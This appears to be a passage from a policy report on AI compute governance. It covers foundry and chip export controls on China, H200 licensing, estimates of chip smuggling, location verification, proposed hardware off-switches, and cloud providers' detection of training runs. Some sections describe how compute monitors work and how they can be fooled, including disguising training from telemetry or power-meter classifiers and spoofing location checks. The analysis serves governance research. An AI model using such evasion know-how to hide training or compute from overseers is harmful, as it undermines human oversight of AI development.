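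TSMC immediately halted the affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer had an American licence, according to sources in AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). These customers can generally still use TSMC's 28 and 40 nm processes, but not with HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC also told its staff to look more closely at parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, the United States or Europe. Samsung suspended some shipments too.

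One source told the reporters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7 nm process until the day the rule took effect, two years after the Huawei discovery. Their orders may have been legal. Chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors can still do useful AI work, and a company can buy many of them.

Changing foundries will not help such a customer much. *Chip supply chains shift* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in June 2026, when TSMC's advanced lines were fully booked, Google, AMD, Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD were turning to Samsung. Samsung is a real alternative for the American companies, but BYD faces the same legal obstacle there as at TSMC, because the presumption applies to every foundry within reach of American law.

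### From wafer to working cluster

Suppose a foundry starts a wafer of AI processors on 4 January 2027. The packaging and shipment dates follow from the Epoch AI intervals given earlier. The other intervals are assumptions: 14 weeks to process the wafer, 4 to build and deliver the servers, and 6 to install them.

| Stage | Date | Who can still stop the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer enters the line | 4 January 2027 | Foundry |
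| Processor leaves the line | 12 April | Foundry, if it still holds the wafer |
| Packaging | 7 June | Packaging company, memory supplier |
| Finished chip ships | 2 August | Chip designer |
| Servers reach the data centre | 30 August | Server maker, until delivery |
| Cluster starts work | 11 October | Data centre operator |

The whole process takes 40 weeks. If the foundry refused new orders from 5 January but finished the wafers already in its line, the customer's clusters would keep growing until October. A stricter cutoff could also stop unfinished wafers and unshipped chips, as TSMC's did in November 2026. In either case, the foundry would have no control over chips already in the data centre.

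Imagine a customer with 100,000 working chips that had been adding 10,000 a month. After a refusal of new wafers only, it would receive about nine more months of deliveries:

100,000 + (9 × 10,000) = 190,000 chips.

It would then stay at 190,000, while a similar company with no restrictions would have 340,000 after two years. The restricted company could finish any training run it had begun, start another, and keep serving its users. It would fall behind gradually, and faster if competitors were also getting better chips. Stockpiles lengthen the delay. Huawei could keep turning TSMC's dies into finished chips long after TSMC stopped making the dies.

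Refusing to sell equipment takes even longer to work, because a foundry can keep using the lithography machines it already has for many years. But those machines need spare parts and skilled engineers to keep running, so an equipment maker that withdrew these could reduce a foundry's existing output as well as limit its growth.

### What China can make by itself

Whether foundries and their suppliers can still restrict China depends on how well Chinese companies can replace them. SMIC makes Huawei's processors without EUV machines. It prints the finest layers with DUV light in several passes, each adding part of the pattern. Every extra pass takes time on a scarce machine and adds another chance of a defect, so a wafer costs more and yields fewer good chips.

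Estimates of the resulting output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, roughly double its 2025 figure, and up to 1.6 million dies across all its AI chips. The estimates may differ partly because some include chips built from TSMC's dies and others don't. All of these figures are forecasts or plans, not counts of finished chips.

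The larger plan would still be modest by American standards. A 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against roughly 1,000 trillion for an H100:

600,000 × 0.8 = 480,000 H100-equivalents.

The data centre that xAI agreed to rent to Anthropic in 2026 has about 300,000 chips. If Huawei met its plan, a year of 910C production would fill about one and a half data centres of that size.

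Memory may be a tighter limit than processors. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, would have been enough for 875,000 chips, had Huawei received them all. That is close to the million chips that Huawei could build from TSMC's dies. Once Chinese companies use up these stocks, they will depend on domestic memory, chiefly from the manufacturer CXMT. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT might make about 2 million stacks in 2026:

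2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips.

That would support less than half of the 600,000 in Huawei's reported plan. Huawei announced the same month that its next AI chips would use memory of its own design, which could raise the limit if the company can produce enough of it.

The behavior of Chinese companies is perhaps better evidence than the forecasts. In November 2026 some AI chip designers were still using TSMC, despite the risk that Washington would close that route, as it then did. Others were acquiring smuggled Nvidia chips on the scale that Nanos and colleagues describe. A company might prefer a foreign chip because it is cheaper or has better software, but so much effort and legal risk suggests that domestic supply falls well short of demand. Foundry controls therefore still constrain Chinese companies, though they have leaked badly and will weaken if SMIC and CXMT expand.

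Chinese foundries need foreign machines to expand. The proposed MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), an American bill, would press the Netherlands, Japan and others to match US limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the United States would extend its own authority over their companies' products. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill among forthcoming legislation. Until it or something like it becomes law, SMIC can keep buying many of the foreign tools it needs to grow, subject to Dutch and Japanese licences.

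### Training and deployment from the foundry's position

A foundry can only reduce the number of chips. It cannot refuse training while permitting deployment, or the reverse, because the owner of the remaining chips decides how to divide them between the two. Heim and Huang expected owners to put an important training run first and make their users wait.

The effect of a refusal depends more on when the computing happens than on whether it is training or serving. A refusal today has no effect on a training run that will finish before October, or on a service that already has enough chips, but it can greatly limit what a developer can train or serve in two years. That may be enough for a government that wants to slow a rival country's AI industry. It is no use to a government that has just learned of a dangerous training run, which would have to turn to whoever operates the data centre.

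American developers are in a different position from Chinese ones. TSMC could in principle refuse to make chips for Nvidia or Google, which would almost stop the growth of American AI within a year. But they are among its best customers, so it has no commercial reason to refuse them, and the American rules exist to protect their supply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* requires exporters who want to sell certain Nvidia chips to China to certify that making them will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips. Foundries also sell to chip designers, not to AI developers. To restrain OpenAI, a foundry would have to cut off Nvidia, and so everyone else who buys Nvidia's chips, or persuade Nvidia to stop selling to OpenAI.

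## What can chip sellers control before and after a sale?

Chip sellers such as Nvidia and AMD can be more selective than a foundry, because they can refuse a single data centre operator and keep supplying everyone else. They have much more power before delivery than after it, and the US government has used that power against China for four years. Congress is considering whether to strengthen control after delivery with mechanisms that verify a chip's location.

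### Changing limits, changing chips

The export controls of October 2022 restricted chips that both reached 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The connection speed threshold singled out chips suited to large training clusters. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips to below the limit, kept most of their processing power, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

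In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so a chip could be restricted for its processing power alone. It also extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS had introduced the 2022 controls with little warning, and explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

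Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less processing power but very fast memory. It performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

296 × 8 = 2,368 TPP.

That is about a seventh of the H100's 16,000. But inference speed often depends on how fast a chip can read the model's weights from memory, so the H20 was still good at running models, though poor value for training them. A shortage of chips may hurt deployment first, as Heim and Huang argue, but a cap on processing power hinders training more than deployment.

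The US government changed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Later that year, after a summit with President Xi, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the much stronger H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 has the same processing power as an H100, with more and faster memory.

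### The rule of January 2026

BIS put this decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Before then, its default was to refuse applications to sell such chips to China. Under the new policy, it judges each application individually. The policy covers chips below 21,000 TPP whose memory bandwidth, the rate at which they read and write data, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's B300 exceeds both limits.

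An exporter has to meet several conditions, which BIS sets out in detail:

- The total processing performance sent to China may not exceed 50 per cent of what American customers have received of the same chip since it went on sale.
- Sales to China may not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from chips meant for American users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from each shipment there, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.
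- The Chinese buyer must describe its security and its customer checks, and the exporter must list any remote users in China and seven other places. Military and intelligence users may not have access.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on weights trained on them to anyone whom the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.

The volume cap still allows large shipments to China. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China, a third of the combined total. The cap counts American shipments from the chip's launch, so Nvidia keeps the allowance even after American buyers have moved on to better chips.

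A laboratory can confirm a chip's capabilities but not how its owner will use it. The rule does not require approved buyers to use the chips for inference rather than training. The condition on weights comes closest to such a limit, since it is meant to control the result of training. Read literally, it would stop a cloud company's customer from publishing an open-weight model trained on the chips. But BIS would depend on companies in China to report a breach, and could not tell from a model's weights which chips had been used to train it.

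### Approved, not shipped

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS's licensing records on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that exporters had applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and that BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD. The committee objected that Alibaba and Tencent are on the Department of War's list of Chinese military companies, which is separate from the rule's own definition of a military user. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

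Few of these chips reached China at first. The records, dated 11 May, mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped". Deliveries were still negligible in July, with officials in both Washington and Beijing scrutinising the trade, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. They then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be:

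$2,400,000,000 ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. According to Reuters, she did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

The January policy appears to be still in force, since Morrison Foerster's summary of BIS's larger rule of 19 November does not list any change to it. BIS can therefore still grant licences, but Nvidia has stopped using the ones it holds. A licence permits a sale but does not require it, and Beijing can also tell Chinese companies not to buy.

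Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive before and after Kress's brief tenure, had lobbied for the sales, arguing that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. His critics in Washington wanted to keep Chinese laboratories short of computing power and preserve the American lead, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues, cited in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives some reason to worry about both extremes, because in it very strict controls speed up a rival's own chip industry and very lax ones invite evasion. The model can't show where the H200 falls between those extremes. China was already investing heavily in its own chips before the United States offered to sell it the H200.

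### How many chips have gone astray?

American export law follows a chip after its first sale, so a buyer may need a licence to resell it or send it to another country. Enforcing this requires noticing when a buyer doesn't apply, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, as extremely constrained. Nvidia often sells to companies that build servers and resell them.

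After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure for a year whether they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). But in the same guidance, BIS said that "bona fide" data centre operators, a term it did not define, need not stop using the chips they already had.

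The largest published estimate of diversion is the figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts from Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws about 25 megawatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. If all the diverted chips were H100s, there would be:

1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.25 = 1,200,000 chips.

That is more than the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS had approved for legal sale to China by May 2026. (Newer chips draw more power each, so there would be fewer of them, but each would do more work.)

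The public evidence is a mismatch in customs data. Chinese customs record where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

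This gap shows only that goods took an indirect route. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which companies may legally sell to China, and trade figures rarely match exactly anyway. Nanos and colleagues therefore also look at prices. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, after a steep rise in 2026, and only AI servers cost that much. They value the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. If a server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, that comes to:

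$11,000,000,000 ÷ $400,000 = 27,500 servers

27,500 × 8 = 220,000 chips.

Even at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, these chips would draw only 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the headline figure. The rest must come from other years and routes. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-export from the United States. They also compare the number of chips that factories ship with the number they can find in data centres outside China. SemiAnalysis sells much of that data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the total. Chips in storage or in data centres that SemiAnalysis has missed would make the estimate too high.

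Diversion of a few hundred thousand chips looks likely, but the figure of 1.5 gigawatts rests on one firm's largely private evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Haydn Belfield, who wrote that most assessments found diversion "relatively small and insignificant". He wrote that before most of the 2026 shipments, and the price data now make it hard to believe.

Nvidia no longer denies that smuggling happens. On 3 December 2026, CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first such acknowledgement. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

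The testimony also showed what a seller can do when it becomes suspicious. Nvidia inspected data centres belonging to Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, and got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in some of the boxes. It stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang still said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Nvidia could refuse the next order, but it could not repossess delivered chips or insist on seeing them all. It also had a commercial interest in trusting a large customer. Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). He denies giving the executive confidential information.

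A seller can also stop supplying a whole region. After the rule of November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Such a halt closes a smuggling route but also cuts off the region's honest customers.

### Locating a chip by the speed of light

Several proposals would let a seller or government check on a chip after delivery. The one closest to use measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

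1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and the time the reply took.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

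(300 × 10) ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres.

The Chinese mainland is further from Singapore than that. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, could not reply in under 25 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network could delay the reply from a chip in the next building. The method therefore needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be, and it could not easily distinguish a chip in northern Vietnam from one just across the Chinese border.

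Researchers Brass and Aarne estimate that a network of several dozen servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million over several years. Dorsey (2026) notes in a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, that developers have demonstrated the technique on H100s. A smuggler could try to extract a chip's secret key and put it in a device that answers from the approved location. Disconnecting the chip would be simpler, and the seller would then know that it was missing but not where it was.

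Nvidia announced a related tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Huang told the Senate that it would help detect and prevent smuggling. It will probably help honest companies find stolen equipment, but if customers have to run it themselves, those who are smuggling chips can leave it off.

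### Meters, licences and off-switches

Knowing a chip's location is not enough to tell what it is doing or to stop it, but other mechanisms might make both possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 paper separate from Ansari's *Beyond Training*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without new fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means the mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype. The table gives the ratings most relevant to a chip seller, and its last column applies them to training and deployment.

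| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Could it treat training and inference differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the data centre | Currently deployable | Only roughly, from how the chips are connected |
| Checking location by software | Near-term | No |
| Registering every chip | Near-term | No |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Not by itself |
| Proving what software ran | Requires R&D | Yes, in principle |
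| Off-switch or expiring licence | Requires R&D | No |
| Limiting connections between chips | Speculative | Yes, by hindering large clusters |

The most detailed design for an off-switch comes from the researcher James Petrie. It would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some essential circuit. Every block would hold an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. The owner would need a new signed licence to top it up, and without one the chip would stop functioning. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use:

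10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors.

That is half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. RAND has described a gentler scheme, in which a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

Either design would let whoever issued the licences stop a training run or a public service years after the chips were sold. But nobody could add the circuits to chips already in use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the work began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

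Controls built into chips would also have to withstand an owner who wanted to remove them. Ansari thinks existing techniques could deal with a company trying to avoid a licence fee. A hostile state could open a chip in a laboratory and alter its circuits, but doing that to thousands of chips one at a time would be prohibitively expensive. It would do better to corrupt the design or manufacture of a whole production run. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering, which inspectors can find later, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with.

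### Could a chip tell training from inference?

A meter that only counted operations could not. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so in a 30-day month it performs:

(8 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 ≈ 2 × 10²¹ operations.

The reading would be the same whether the chip had been used to train a model or to answer questions all month. To detect a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator would have to add up the readings of about 48,000 such chips and know that they had all been running the same job.

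Other signals are more informative. The H100 already has counters that record memory use and traffic to neighbouring chips as well as operations. Researchers have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy, using power and network measurements from clusters and readings from individual machines. But the operator was cooperating in those tests, and nobody has systematically tested the method against a user who disguises the work. The H100's counters were built to find faults, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges them the weakest basis for monitoring a hostile owner.

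A stronger approach would use the secure enclave, a protected area of the chip that can sign a statement about which software ran. The statement could prove to an outsider that a job was inference without revealing the model. Ansari finds that the technology so far covers only jobs on a single chip, while a frontier training run uses thousands of chips. Training and inference may also become harder to separate, because in reinforcement learning a model produces many answers and learns from them.

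Limiting the connections between chips would avoid the problem of classification. Suppose a chip could exchange data quickly with an approved group of neighbours, but at less than 1 gigabyte per second with any other chip. A group large enough to hold a model could serve users normally, but conventional training across thousands of chips would be very slow. This reverses the argument that hardware suppliers can constrain deployment but not training, and returns to the idea behind the 2022 connection test. But developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these models are small by frontier standards. If the methods keep improving, the limit will become much less useful before anyone can build it into chips.

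### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering only the milder of these mechanisms. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters about plans to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. But the Chip Security Act, which he and seven other members introduced that May, is about verifying chips' location.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate a security mechanism for reliably checking whether advanced chips sent abroad had been diverted. The department could choose among several methods, including regular inspections, statements from the companies involved, and location checks like the one described above. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random, because a smuggler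 who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. A requirement that Commerce could satisfy with company statements alone would add little to the promises buyers already make.

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argues that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any hidden control, and that customers would lose trust in the chips. Ansari objects on political grounds that countries which import chips will not want the United States to be able to switch them off. Supporters reply in the fact sheet *The Chip Security Act* that the bill rules out such features, but the clause they cite provides only that nobody may read the bill as requiring them. The clause answers the charge that Congress is ordering a kill switch, but it would not stop a company from adding one or a later Congress from demanding one.

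The industry also doubts that tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The committee's text partly addresses the industry's concern by requiring only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology have endorsed the bill, but they might well profit from it.

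In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but it was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Choosing who gets scarce chips

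Nvidia can already decide whom it supplies first, without any new law or hardware. When demand exceeds supply, it can sell one cloud company its newest chips months before a competitor gets them, and so influence which AI developers grow fastest. There is little public evidence of how it makes these choices, and none that it has used them to make a developer train or deploy models more safely. Competition law may limit how far it can favour one customer over another. The January rule also limits its choices by putting American orders ahead of Chinese ones.

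If Nvidia refused to supply AI developers, some would be affected more than others. Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, so it could shift some of its work to those, though this would take time and engineering work. A developer that had written its software only for Nvidia's chips would find it harder to switch. Neither would lose the chips already running its models. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, Nvidia would have to persuade the cloud companies not to let them use its chips, or refuse to supply the cloud companies as well.

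## What can a cloud provider see, and whom can it refuse?

A cloud provider keeps the chips it rents out, so it can disconnect a customer's machines the same day it becomes suspicious. Nvidia sells its chips, and when it grew suspicious of Megaspeed, it could only refuse the next order. A cloud provider also knows roughly how hard a customer's machines are working, because it operates the data centre and bills the customer. But it can observe and cut off only its own customers, and several leading AI developers own their data centres.

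### Four roles for a provider

The fullest account of what providers could do for regulators comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compare compute providers with banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and stop some transactions. They propose four roles:

- *Securing* means protecting a customer's weights, data and algorithms from theft. Providers already do this with guards, firewalls and separation between customers. Heim and colleagues think these measures stop most opportunistic thieves but would almost certainly fail against state-backed hackers. A failure here undermines the other roles, because a thief can run stolen weights on somebody else's chips.
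- *Record keeping* means storing information about who rented which chips and when. It helps investigators trace an incident to a developer afterwards.
- *Verifying* means actively checking what customers say. If a developer declares several small training runs, for example, the provider can check that its usage doesn't look like one large run.
- *Enforcing* means restricting a customer's access. The provider can close the account, but it can also pause a job or reduce the number of chips until the customer produces an approval.

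Providers already routinely keep records and close accounts. Blocking a particular model is much harder, since the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to know which model was running.

### Sold chips and rented chips

In December 2023 BIS was considering what to do about Chinese companies that rented restricted chips. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, answered with a comparison between selling a chip and renting it out:

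| Control over | Chip after it is sold | Chip while it is rented out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only | Provider can exclude a country, if it checks customers properly |
| User | First buyer only | Provider can keep checking identity and withdraw access |
| Use | None | Provider sees how much compute the customer uses |
| Later changes | None | Provider can restrict or end access at any time |

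The middle column would improve if Congress required location checks. The entry on use also overstates the advantage of renting, because a provider can estimate a project's scale, but not its purpose, from the amount of compute it uses.

Heim and Egan concluded that the United States should not ban Chinese customers outright. They wanted providers to deny large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, and the government to tighten the rules quickly if a serious danger appeared. They argued that a general ban would send customers to less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own capacity. BIS went further in November 2026, when it began to require a licence for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster.

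### How a provider could recognise training

A cloud provider can most easily start with its billing records, which list the type and number of chips a customer rents, how they are connected and how many hours they are used. The customer can hardly falsify any of these. Somebody who rents tens of thousands of closely connected chips for three months probably intends to train a large model. The provider can use these records to rule out nearly all its other customers.

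The same records put a ceiling on the customer's compute. Suppose a developer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so together they could perform at most:

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

No customer achieves the full rated speed. At 34 per cent of it, a rate that Heim and colleagues use in an example of their own, the total would be:

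(3.1 × 10²⁶) × 0.34 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is just above the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. The calculation shows that a training run of this size was possible, but the developer could have used the three months for a dozen small training runs or for serving users instead.

A provider can look for signs of a large training run in how its machines behave. Large-scale training keeps the chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and the machines exchange data with each other in regular patterns but have little contact with the internet. When a model is serving the public, the machines' activity varies with the number of requests, and they constantly send answers out. Six providers, large and small, told Heim and colleagues in 2023 and 2024 that companies like theirs often already collect measurements of this kind to keep their services running. A provider could also ask large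 customers to declare what they are doing, then investigate if the measurements don't match.

Heim and colleagues warn that the 5 per cent error rate of early software for classifying AI jobs may be too high when a false alarm means a report to the government. To see why, suppose a provider screens 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are undeclared training runs, and that the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would catch 19 of the 20, but it would also flag:

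980 × 0.05 = 49 innocent jobs.

Nearly three quarters of its 68 alarms would be false. That might be tolerable if the provider responded to an alarm by calling the customer, but not if it closed the customer's account.

Newer results are better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 162 different jobs on nine GPU models and distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They used nine basic readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. At their error rates, the provider in the example would catch 19 or all 20 of the training runs and raise about 30 false alarms.

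They also tried to defeat their own software over five rounds, using 20 types of disguise. The software recognised most of them, but its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest unfamiliar jobs. Training is difficult to hide completely because it includes a step that inference lacks, in which the chips work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. This step takes about twice as much calculation as producing the answer. But the largest tests used eight GPUs, and a frontier training run uses thousands of times as many.

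Even a perfect classifier would not show the provider which model the customer was training, on what data, or whether anyone had tested it for dangerous abilities. A model for designing medicines could produce the same power readings and bill as one for designing toxins. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for providers to routinely read customers' code and data. They hope customers will one day use chips' secure enclaves to prove particular facts, such as that they ran a required safety test, but no provider had fully deployed such a system when they wrote.

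### A few contracts or millions of requests

A know-your-customer (KYC) check costs time and money, so it works best when there are few customers and each is spending a lot. The 90-day contract above involves 40,000 chips for 2,160 hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs:

40,000 × 2,160 × $2 ≈ $173 million.

A provider could spend $100,000 investigating the customer's owners and source of funds and add less than 0.1% to the price. Banks already investigate their riskiest clients this way. The provider would also have time to do it, because a contract of this size takes weeks to arrange.

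Inference is much less convenient. Ansari points out that the requests are numerous, small and often generated by other software. Take the earlier example of a service with 300 million users, and assume that each sends ten requests a day. If an automatic check wrongly flagged one request in 10,000, staff would have to review:

3,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 300,000 requests every day.

Reading users' requests also invades privacy more than measuring a training run does, because requests can reveal a person's illness or legal trouble, while the measurements reveal something about a company's business. And the cloud provider usually has no relationship with these users. Its customer is the developer, which holds their accounts and is better placed to check them.

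A provider can still check a company that runs a large service, because it rents about as many chips as a company training a model. The difficult case is a customer who rents sixteen H100s to run an open-weight model, which costs $32 an hour at the same assumed price. A KYC scheme that begins at the scale of frontier training would not cover this customer, and one that did would also have to cover many universities and small businesses. Heim and Egan suggest that providers report total smaller-scale use by region every six months, which could reveal a national trend but would not identify an individual dangerous user.

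### Developers that own their data centres

In much of the industry, the provider and the developer are the same company, but the argument for using providers as intermediaries assumes that they are different. The entries for OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba in this table describe the end of 2025, and the others describe 2026.

| Developer | Owns or rents | Outside providers that could refuse it |
|---|---|---|
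| Google DeepMind | Owns, through Google | None of importance |
| xAI | Owns, through SpaceX | None of importance |
| Meta | Both; owns large data centres and has rented from CoreWeave and Google | Those two, for the rented part |
| Alibaba | Both; runs its own cloud and has reportedly rented in Southeast Asia | Foreign operators, for the rented part |
| OpenAI | Rents nearly all | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others |
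| Anthropic | Rents nearly all; plans its own data centres | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others |

Anthropic may not stay in the last row. According to its stock market filing, it plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Each developer that moves to its own data centres has one fewer company that could refuse to serve it.

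Google can keep records on Google DeepMind, but a regulator would have little reason to trust those records. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to escape the rules by describing its work as internal. They suggest protecting whistleblowers, inspecting the data centres directly, and perhaps making permission to operate conditional on compliance.

An inspector could also measure a chip's power use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) used a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models new to the software. This measurement is harder for the owner to falsify than the chip's own reports, but nobody is likely to put a laboratory probe on every chip in a data centre.

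*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a more practical arrangement, with one meter on the supply to the whole building. In ordinary training, all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

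The rhythm drifts as machines heat up or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues follow it with a method developed for tracking sounds in sonar. In their simulations, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The best disguise they found defeated most of the five-minute tests, but over a whole day the method still caught 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. The disguise also made training so inefficient that the developer needed roughly two to four times as much compute.

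These figures are promising for monitoring a company that owns its chips, but they come entirely from simulated power data. The meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other jobs with a similar cycle would trigger it. It would also work less well if developers adopted training methods in which chips don't pause together.

### Providers that invest and compete

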